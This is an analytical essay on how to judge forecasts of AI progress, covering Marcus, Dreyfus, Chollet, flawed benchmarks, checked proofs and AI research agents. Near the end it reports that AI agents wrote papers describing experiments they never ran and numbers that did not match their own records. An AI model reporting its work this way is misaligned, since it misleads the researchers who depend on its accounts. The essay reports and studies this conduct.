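The bold forecaster matches the cautious one's score only if the judge accepts that two-thirds of the events that didn't happen nearly did. A judge who accepts that should also ask which of the events that happened nearly didn't. If the judge counts two of those as half an event each, the cautious forecaster is well ahead again. This is only an illustration, but it shows why bold forecasters need a great deal of leniency, applied only to the events that didn't happen.

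Forecasters should also not decide for themselves how much of a predicted event happened. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance, and later decides that it was 80% of the way to happening, has a squared error of zero.

Partial credit makes more sense when the outcome is a matter of degree, as a slowdown in AI is. Even then, it's better to forecast the quantity itself, such as how far loss will fall in a year, so that the forecast's error can be measured.

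### Marcus marks his own predictions

Gary Marcus publicly grades his own forecasts every year, which few forecasters do. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions for that year. At the end of the year, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released.

Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described 2024. This is a good way to test vague forecasts, because a vague statement often sounds right until there is another one beside it. Habryka gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7:

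| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Marcus's mark | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 1, with an asterisk | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 1 | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 |
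| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 1 | 0.1 |

Some of Habryka's marks look harsh. Each mark depends on what counts as the opposite of the forecast, and for corporate adoption he considered only two outcomes, "very close to zero" or among the fastest of any technology in American history. His evidence was that every company was trying to adopt AI. Marcus replied that trying AI out isn't the same as adopting it, and several others in the discussion agreed. Marcus called the whole exercise uncharitable. Habryka allowed that a fair judge might give 4 out of 7, or at a stretch 5.

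Habryka seems to be right about the number of models. He counted more than 20, from more than ten companies. Marcus said people had been surprised when he predicted so many. That may be true, but he had given an upper limit, and the real number was at least double it.

The prediction of no massive advance matters most here, because it's the only one of the seven predictions about progress slowing down. Marcus deserves credit for the part about GPT-5. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%. It didn't arrive, so the market's squared error was 0.58. If Marcus had put the chance at 20%, his squared error would have been 0.04.

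But OpenAI also announced o1 and o3 in 2024, and Habryka thought reasoning models were the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Others in the discussion thought they were overrated. Since OpenAI announced o3 eleven days before the end of the year and released it the following April, one could say that a massive advance half-happened in 2024. Suppose Marcus had given 80% to no massive advance and an enthusiast had given it 20%. If the outcome counted as half true, both would have a squared error of 0.09. Marcus acknowledged the problem but still gave himself the full point.

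One commenter suggested a version of the forecast that would have been clearly correct: no model released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter added that few well-informed people would have disagreed. The same applies to the close-call defense in general, because the part of the 2024 forecasts that came true concerned only one method, larger pretraining, and many enthusiasts had expected it too.

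Marcus openly admits some of his misses. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of money, and later wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He also predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. He later called this overstated but asked for partial credit, which seems reasonable as long as enthusiasts can ask for it too, including for o3.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence, which was an improvement. He later counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones as correct. If "high confidence" means about 95%, that is the expected score, so by his own count he was well calibrated. The score is weaker evidence of insight, because many of the seventeen were safe. For example, he predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI's power consumption would rise. He also predicted that hallucinations and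 reasoning errors would persist, which could happen however fast models improved.

The count leaves out the other eight predictions, which were riskier. He said with medium confidence that 2025 could well be the year when major AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2025.

Marcus put the forecast closest to a stall in his low-confidence group. He wrote that 2025 might pass without a model widely agreed to be a huge leap across the board, and that there might instead be more models like o1, very good where developers could create high-quality synthetic data but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. The first part held up well, given how many people found GPT-5 underwhelming. The second was too pessimistic, but he had allowed for that by saying beforehand how unsure he was. A forecaster who gives something a 40% chance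 has a squared error of only 0.16 if it doesn't happen, and so doesn't need to argue that it almost did.

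## When was the real question a different one?

Some forecasts look wrong only because people misread them. A forecaster can fairly say that the real question was a different one if the original text, read in full, supports that. Gary Marcus's best-known essay mostly supports his defense. As he says, it was largely about whether bigger models would be enough to reach AGI. But he also wrote in it that deep learning might already be running into limits, and his later accounts of the essay are inconsistent about that part.

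### What Marcus wrote in 2022

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Deep learning means training large neural networks on large amounts of data, and all modern language models depend on it. He made four main claims:

- Bigger models predict words better, but that isn't the same as genuine comprehension.
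- The "scaling laws" that relate a model's size and data to its performance are only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and "might not hold forever".
- Deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". His evidence was research suggesting that bigger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
- Trustworthy AI will very likely need symbols as well as neural networks.

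A symbol in this sense is a code that stands for something and that a program handles by fixed rules, as a calculator handles numbers. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs are usually called neurosymbolic AI. Marcus pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

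He expected hybrid systems to do better than either approach alone, and wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years. He did not say that AI would stop improving, and he did not want to abandon deep learning. He gave no date, no test and no number of further advances.

The title gave a different impression. It's in the present tense, and its subject is deep learning as a whole rather than the idea that scaling is enough. The subtitle was a question about what it would take for AI to make "real progress", which implied it wasn't making any. Anyone who read only those two lines would have expected a stall soon. Some critics also got the title wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, replied that AI was not hitting a wall, though Marcus hadn't claimed it was.

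Only Marcus's claim about scaling limits is a stall forecast. It did badly at first, because OpenAI was showing GPT-4 to Bill Gates five months later. It did better afterwards, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell between GPT-4 and late 2025. Marcus had hedged the claim with "may" and "perhaps", so it shouldn't count much against him.

### Four years of rereading

In March 2024, Marcus went through the essay almost line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked about a dozen statements "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, but said that this was "not really what the paper was about", because the paper was about obstacles to general intelligence. He made a reasonable concession by saying he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean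 progress in all of them. But he left out the sentence about scaling limits, which GPT-4 had made look worse than any other.

By February 2025, the press had reported disappointing results from bigger models. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus again credited the essay with anticipating a slowdown, which he called "the slowing of pure LLMs" (large language models). The one miss he admitted was not foreseeing how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work. He called the essay "bang on" in most other respects.

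He also noted that there had been one more huge advance since 2022, and said he had been agnostic about how many more there would be. That's accurate, but because he was agnostic, he can't take much credit for the number. The outcome was "broadly consistent" with his warnings, as he said, but zero or three advances would have been consistent with them too.

When Hoffmann suggested in *'Not on the Best Path'* that the field seemed to have reached diminishing returns, Marcus said he had coined that phrase, presumably as applied to language models, in the 2022 essay. In the same answer, he described the essay as being about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI. That description was fair, since the essay was about both diminishing returns and AGI, but he can't then fairly tell people who remember the forecast of diminishing returns that they have misread him.

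In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published that same February, Marcus (2025) reprinted two paragraphs that he called central to the essay. They cover comprehension and the claim that scaling laws might not last forever, and they support his reading well. The reprint ends just before the sentence about already running into scaling limits, so its readers wouldn't know that he had thought the limits might have arrived before GPT-4.

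Marcus also came to describe the forecast more confidently. In December 2025 he wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that his target had been the idea that scaling language models would be enough for general intelligence, and added, "I said it would never work. It didn't." The original essay was more careful. For instance, he answered Sam Altman's expectation that computers would soon think and give medical advice with "Maybe, but maybe not." The closest he came to "never" was writing, near the end, that no single approach to AI will ever be enough on its own. And by December 2025 a forecast of "never" could only have held so far, not come true.

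In May 2026 Marcus (2026) complained on X that many people misremembered the essay or had never read it. He wrote that it was about the need for more than pure scaling, not about revenue or AI's upper limits, and that its substance was "100% correct". He is right that it wasn't about revenue or the limits of AI, but it was about the limits of deep learning. "100% correct" is also inconsistent with the miss he had admitted 15 months earlier.

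The defense also doesn't apply to what Marcus wrote elsewhere. In July 2024, Marcus (2024) predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though without disappearing completely. It is not a misreading to call that a forecast of a stall, or at least of a collapse. Less than two years later he strongly praised Claude Code, which has a generative model at its center.

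### Was he right about symbols?

Marcus has good evidence that he didn't invent his reading after the fact. In May 2022, well before the public saw GPT-4, he was attacking the idea that scaling would produce general intelligence, though he conceded that scaling might be better than anything else available. He called for hybrids even earlier. His July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, quotes his 2018 paper, which proposed combining deep learning with symbolic systems and described deep learning as one tool among many.

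It was also a risky opinion. He reports that Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2018 that building hybrids was like adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of making an electric car. Hinton said recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still thinks adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". If leading researchers rejected a claim and it then came true, the person who made it deserves real credit.

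Symbolic tools help. When xAI launched its model Grok 4 in 2025, it published a chart of results on a very hard exam. Marcus points out that extra computing power was bringing smaller gains, and that giving the model tools raised its scores dramatically. He also cites a study by Apple researchers in which models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without writing code. According to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost never succeeded with eight. When other researchers later let models write code, the models did much better.

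The two Hanoi results are consistent. If neural networks are poor at following long procedures and programs are good at it, models should fail without code and succeed with it. That's what happened, so it is unfair to accuse Marcus of counting both failure and success in his favor.

The trouble is how much he now counts as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, define it as an approach that integrates neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In practice he has applied the idea to parts of AI systems that have little in common:

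| System | The part Marcus counted as symbolic | When he said so |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | A tree search written by programmers | 2022 |
| Language models that look up documents before answering | The lookup | 2024 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 | Rules that checked some of its answers | 2025 |
| GPT-4 | Filters in its guardrails, though he only suspected these | 2025 |
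| OpenAI's o3 | Python code that the model writes and runs | 2025 |
| Claude Code | The ordinary program around the model | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Models of its surroundings that it builds while working | 2026 |

The entry for AlphaGo helps him, because it shows that his definition was already broad in 2022. He also described Google Search in that essay as a mixture of the two approaches. But a definition that broad makes his forecast less impressive, because if AlphaGo and Google Search were hybrids, some of the most successful AI in the world was already neurosymbolic when he said AI would need to become so. Three months before the essay came out, OpenAI had also announced a version of GPT-3 that used a web browser.

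The GPT-4 entry is the most damaging. In February 2025 Marcus treated GPT-4 as the last giant leap before pure scaling ran out. By July he thought it probably wasn't a pure language model, because of those filters. If a word filter makes a model impure, nearly every chatbot the public has used is neurosymbolic. The rules for R1 raise a similar problem. They checked answers during training, but every neural network needs some program to compute its errors during training.

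In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus based his argument about Claude Code on leaked source code. At its center he found a 3,167-line program with 486 branch points, which he compared to classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, though he called the symbolic part "a mess". The leak shows that the program exists, but not how much of the improvement came from it. Finding that out would require running an older model inside Claude Code and a newer model outside it. If the older model did nearly as well as the newer one, Marcus would have a strong case.

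Finding that the best AI product of 2026 contains or uses ordinary code would barely support his view, because almost every software product does. His view might make this 99% likely, but the rival view, that deep learning is enough, would make it about 97% likely. Someone who started at even odds between the two should therefore raise their confidence in his view from 50% to only 50.5%.

He could have made a riskier forecast, that the best systems of 2026 would depend on rules people had written about how the world works. If that outcome was 60% likely under his view and 10% likely under the rival view, success would have raised confidence in his view from 50% to 86%, and failure would have lowered it to 31%. His praise in the essay for symbols as the best way to handcraft knowledge points toward this forecast, but he never committed to it.

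A pure language model that reached AGI with no search, code, filters or rule-based checks would clearly refute him. That will probably never happen, whether or not he is right, because a code interpreter is easy to add and no company has a reason to leave it out.

GPT-6 Astra shows why the definition matters. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems must work out unfamiliar environments. With a new harness, the software that connects a model to its task, it scored 99%. ARC Prize also found that Astra built compact symbolic models of these environments, recording details such as positions and lengths in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade.

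Marcus did predict that such models would be useful, when many of his critics dismissed them. But it isn't clear how they came about. If OpenAI's engineers designed a symbolic component, that supports Marcus. If a neural network learned to keep symbolic notes because training rewarded it for solving problems, Hinton's side could claim the result just as easily, since they had hoped that intelligent behavior would emerge from data and deep learning without being designed in. Marcus said that his response was very tentative and that outsiders didn't know much about how Astra worked, which was a good reason to wait before claiming vindication.

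### The philosopher and the chess program

Like Marcus, the philosopher Dreyfus said that people misread him. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus thought this was absurd. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), with two years left before Simon's deadline, he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

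Two years later, Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had arranged the game. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a computing newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that his remark had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

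This is right as a reading of that sentence, which is in the present tense and even suggests, with "still", that things might change. Dreyfus repeated the point in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), after the writer Alvin Toffler took him to mean that no computer would ever play amateur chess. Dreyfus called his remark "a correct report of the state of the art". It did describe the state of the art at the time rather than predict the future, though it may not have been quite correct, since his own 1965 paper quotes Simon and his colleagues as saying that a program had played two "passable amateur games" in 1957.

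The rest of the paper was not. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess in one that he thought digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He had an argument for this:

- To choose a move, a program has to judge whether a piece is in danger.
- That depends on the rest of the position, such as who has the initiative and whether a checkmate is possible.
- Those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.
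- A programmer who keeps refining the definitions will therefore end up going in a circle.

Dreyfus wrote that at that point the limits would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He added that the boundary was near, and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. Significant progress in chess, he argued, would require an entirely different kind of computer.

People at the time noticed. A magazine item from 1966, reprinted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, summed up his view of Simon's predictions as that computers "can't, and won't". Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written his sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. He also pressed him to say whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus's way of finding the boundary had failed its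 first test. If it wasn't, the boundary lay somewhere beyond the level of many human players, and researchers weren't deluding themselves by aiming for that level. (Papert was hardly neutral. He compared Dreyfus's conclusions to those of his maiden Aunt Agatha.)

The defeat alone didn't refute Dreyfus, because he called himself a rank amateur and "a small extent" could include beating him. In 1972 he admitted the loss and now claimed that Greenblatt's program seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limits of digital computers. That forecast of a stall was wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer that searched through moves and scored positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

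Dreyfus deserves credit for seeing that Simon was far too optimistic, since what Simon predicted would take ten years took forty. Dreyfus was also right that a chess player who could use a machine to calculate would be a formidable opponent. But the sentence he defended hardly needed defending, and the argument around it was wrong.

### What Chollet said before and after o3

François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, is a useful comparison because he said in advance what would change his mind. He had also designed ARC-AGI, a test made up of colored-grid puzzles. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored 5%.

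In June 2024, François Chollet argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Francois Chollet*, 2024) that language models mostly memorize, and that scaling up what they have memorized doesn't increase their intelligence "one bit". Asked what would change his mind, he said he would need to see many cases of a model handling a task that was truly novel to it. He added that his ARC benchmark wasn't perfect, and that if a model did well on it, one would have to look at how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorization. That August he gave a talk on the same theme, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

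In December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet began his response, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by conceding that o3 was a genuine breakthrough and could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He said that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, but he didn't use this to dismiss the result.

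He also said that o3 was not AGI. He had already called the test imperfect in June, so this did not change the question. His treatment of his claim about language models is harder to defend. He wrote that o3 fixed their fundamental limitation by searching for a chain of reasoning steps that would solve the puzzle. On that view, o3 was more than a language model, so language models had still not passed his test. But he admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. Someone who thinks o3 was just a language model with better training could fairly say that Chollet had lost the argument and changed what counted as a language model.

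Chollet had for some time recommended combining deep learning with a search for programs, and he said that o3 confirmed the power of this general idea. To his credit, he also explained how o3 differed from what he had meant. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, not code that a computer could run and check, and it relied on reasoning examples labelled by human experts. Marcus, by contrast, quotes Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, and adds that reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI too.

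Chollet also made a new forecast that could be proved wrong. He said o3 might score under 30% on the next version of his test, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, which was not the one he had tested, scored about 3%. He also said people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

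### Telling a correction from a rewrite

When someone says a forecast was misread, a good check is to put the claimed meaning into the original text and see what no longer fits. "Scaling language models won't be enough for AGI" fits most of Marcus's essay but not the title or the sentence about scaling limits. "No chess program plays well in 1965" fits one sentence of Dreyfus's paper but leaves out its main argument. An author can fairly disown a headline, especially one an editor chose, but can't fairly disown a paragraph they wrote.

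It also helps to know when the forecaster first gave the new reading. Marcus gave his within two months of the essay, and Chollet warned about the limits of his test half a year before o3.

Most misreadings hurt a forecaster's reputation, but some help it, and an honest forecaster corrects both kinds. When bigger models disappointed people in late 2024, many thought that Marcus had predicted it. If the essay wasn't about limits, he should have said so then, but he accepted the credit.

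Finally, it should still be possible for the corrected forecast to turn out wrong. Marcus has proposed a test that might allow this. He told Hoffmann that he would be impressed by an AI system that could watch a new film and reliably explain the characters' motives, the jokes and the irony. This is a good test of whether AI understands films, but any system that passes will almost certainly run some code along the way, so he would need to say beforehand whether its success would count for or against his view of deep learning.

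## When does AI only look as if it is progressing?

AI only looks as if it is progressing when scores rise without any gain in the ability the scores should reflect. This does happen, so the false-progress defense ("it only looks like progress") is sometimes right. But people use it to make three different claims, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others:

| The claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
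|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | An audit finds bad grading or leaked answers | Models do just as well on sound problems that nobody has published |
| Models passed the test without the ability its designers wanted to measure | Scores collapse after small changes that wouldn't trouble a person | Models also succeed at quite different tasks that need the same ability |
| The ability is real but narrow | Models keep failing at neighboring tasks while they improve at the tested one | The improvement spreads to tasks that developers didn't train for |

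Sceptics deny that AI got better only if they make one of the first two claims. Those who say an ability is real but narrow concede some progress. They can use this reply to defend a forecast about how widely AI would improve, but not a forecast that models would stop improving. To defend his denials that models had improved, Ed Zitron would need one of the first two claims to be true of nearly every test on which scores had risen.

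### Bad grading and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models repair software. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection and removed the bad ones.

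Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

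The models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models about the problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the official fix from a problem's ID alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve as written.

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified could have misled a sceptic as badly as an enthusiast, because unfair tests make models look worse than they are and leaked answers make them look better. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible honest score was 83.6%. Models were close to that limit in the six months before the audit, when the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. A sceptic could easily have cited that slow rise as evidence that progress in coding had stalled. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test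 "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some hidden tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

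It is possible to work out how much of that rise the broken problems could explain. Suppose the best early model passed none of them and the best later model passed them all. On the remaining 70% of the test, the score would still have risen from 33% to 72%. So even on the assumption that most favors the sceptic, performance on the sound problems more than doubled. (This takes for granted that the audit caught nearly all the bad problems and that models hadn't memorized the rest. OpenAI found some leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro, but far fewer than in the older test.)

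A sceptic who says a test is flawed should be willing to do this sort of calculation. Nearly every large test has some bad questions, and finding them shows that the score is inexact, but the models may still have improved.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A test can have correct answers and still not measure what its designers hoped. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences like these:

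- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it's the suitcase. Grammar can't tell you which, because the sentences differ by only one word. People use common sense about objects and containers, and Levesque expected that a machine would need to do the same. Guessing gets 50% right, and people get about 95%.

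Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what happened next. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 similar problems. In May 2019 a language model that Kocijan had worked on as a graduate student reached 72.5% on the main collection, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Yet the paper, whose authors include two of the challenge's organizers as well as Gary Marcus, denies that this showed common sense. It gives several reasons:

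- Some sentences were easier than they looked. In 37 of the 273 standard examples, word associations give the answer away. If a storm brings a tree down on a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.
- When other researchers tightened the grading, removed such clues and corrected for answers that might have leaked into training data, scores dropped significantly.
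- Models that chose the right noun often couldn't give, or even pick out, the right explanation for the choice.
- A model trained for this one task might know that large things don't fit into small ones when it interprets pronouns, but fail to use that knowledge anywhere else.
- The sentences covered only a small part of common sense. They hardly touched on what people believe about other people's beliefs, for example.

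The second and third reasons are the strongest because they are based on what happened when researchers changed the test. A person who understands the trophy sentence can also explain it. The fourth was only a possibility, and by the paper's own account, the research it cites had studied models with special training for the task, not newer ones that managed without it.

It is mostly unfair to suspect the people who set this test of calling it the wrong test only because machines passed it, since the objection was on record long before any machine did. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Several other researchers said similar things over the next few years. Kocijan and colleagues print the email and say that Hofstadter was right and they were wrong. They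 had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, machines would have to use it too.

Bayes' rule shows how much depended on that assumption. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a program has common sense, and that it would pass the test 95% of the time if it did. If a program without common sense would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should raise her confidence from 10% to 68%. If such a program could use clever tricks to pass 60% of the time, her confidence should rise only to 15%. In his email, Hofstadter was in effect arguing that the second case applied.

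But weak evidence that models have common sense is not strong evidence that they lack it, and the paper leans toward claiming that they lack it when it says that the problem of common sense still stands. Its authors said they might be persuaded by a system that could read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. AI systems now do both every day, though they make mistakes. Someone who relied on the Winograd case in 2022 to argue that language models were getting nowhere would have been wrong, even though they were right that passing the test was weak evidence of common sense.

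The proposed tests are also harder to grade, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. A computer can mark a choice between a trophy and a suitcase, but a person has to judge an essay. Tests that capture common sense better therefore leave more room to argue about whether a machine has passed.

### What a checked proof settles

Mathematics offers a way around the grading problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026). Some came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the author's confidence and fame don't affect the result.

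If the problem was open, a proof checked in Lean rules out the claim that the test was flawed. The answer could not have leaked into the training data, because nobody had it, and a strict program did the grading. People only have to check that the statement in Lean matches the theorem claimed in the paper. The two sometimes differ. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, notes a gap between them in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. But comparing two statements is much less work than checking a long proof.

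A checked proof also makes it hard to claim that the model passed without having the ability, if the ability is proving theorems. A model that proves an open conjecture can prove theorems, whatever method it uses. If the ability is understanding, the question stays open. Torres describes mathematicians organizing to extract a readable argument from a machine-verified proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, because nobody yet understands the proof.

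The proof can't show whether the model is good at anything else. The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (training material made by machines) "with no generality whatsoever". He said no one could tell which from the first report.

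This is a fair use of the defense. Marcus accepted that there were results to explain, and said he would need to know how the system was designed and trained, how often it failed, and whether it wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. The last question matters because a method that improves by having a computer check thousands of attempts will be hard to use in fields where no computer can do the checking, such as history or management.

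The truth could easily lie between his two possibilities, though. A system might be brilliant at mathematics, very good at programming and mediocre at planning a research project. We can only find out by testing it on all three.

### Where nobody has an answer key

Several groups have tried to test AI on tasks that have no answer key. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own experiment, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

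虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, describes the experiment. Kapoor's team chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, and gave the research question of each to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. The researchers who had written each human paper then marked the system's work on the same question. They were better judges than ordinary reviewers because they had spent months on that question. They gave the system's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

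The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote respectable surveys of earlier work, and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't reconsider when its method failed. It kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, and it finished with much of its time and computing budget unused. Some other researchers blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem. Two papers are also a tiny sample.

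Larger tests have had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists at American national laboratories chose the directions from their own unpublished work and set the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records. In a third test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

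Torres summarizes a more encouraging result from a twelve-week project in which 936 agents produced 936 studies. Raters who didn't know which papers were which scored the agents' work above recent human preprints for rigor and measured claims, but below them for novelty and significance. Together, these results suggest that AI agents can do some open-ended research, but are not as good at it as they are at proving theorems.

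It is harder to say whether the chasm is growing. To show that it is, researchers would have to give the same kind of open-ended test to older and newer models and find slower improvement than in mathematics. Each of these experiments is closer to a measurement at a single point in time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models, which should help.

A pass mark that demands perfection can also hide progress. Suppose a paper has to meet ten conditions, and meeting one doesn't make it any easier to meet the others. An agent that meets each condition half the time will write an acceptable paper about once in a thousand attempts. If it improves to 80% on each, it will succeed about once in nine. A count of perfect papers could therefore stay at zero through years of steady improvement and then climb quickly. (The 114 failures of integrity are a different matter,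 and no choice of pass mark excuses them.)

A sceptic who forecast that AI would be slow to master open-ended research has good evidence so far. That evidence doesn't support the forecast that AI would stop improving, and Kapoor and colleagues don't use it that way. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

### More code, but not much more software

Sometimes an AI ability is real and useful, but its benefits don't reach the customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied records of the work and AI tool use of more than 100,000 software developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the separate changes that a developer saves to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

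MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects than developers without them, but made only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

The researchers blame the parts of the job that people still do. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that code review was one such bottleneck, using data from 718 companies. After a company adopted AI agents, its programmers took longer to review each other's code, left more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Some of that extra work was probably needed because the AI's code was worse, so not all of the 180% was a gain.

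A large speedup in one step of a project can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI lets developers write code 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the writing takes about 13 hours and the whole release about 77, so the same people can make 30% more releases. If AI wrote all the code instantly and without mistakes, a release would still take 64 hours, and they could make only 56% more. Real projects are messier than this, but the example shows why the number of releases is a poor measure of how good the AI is at coding.

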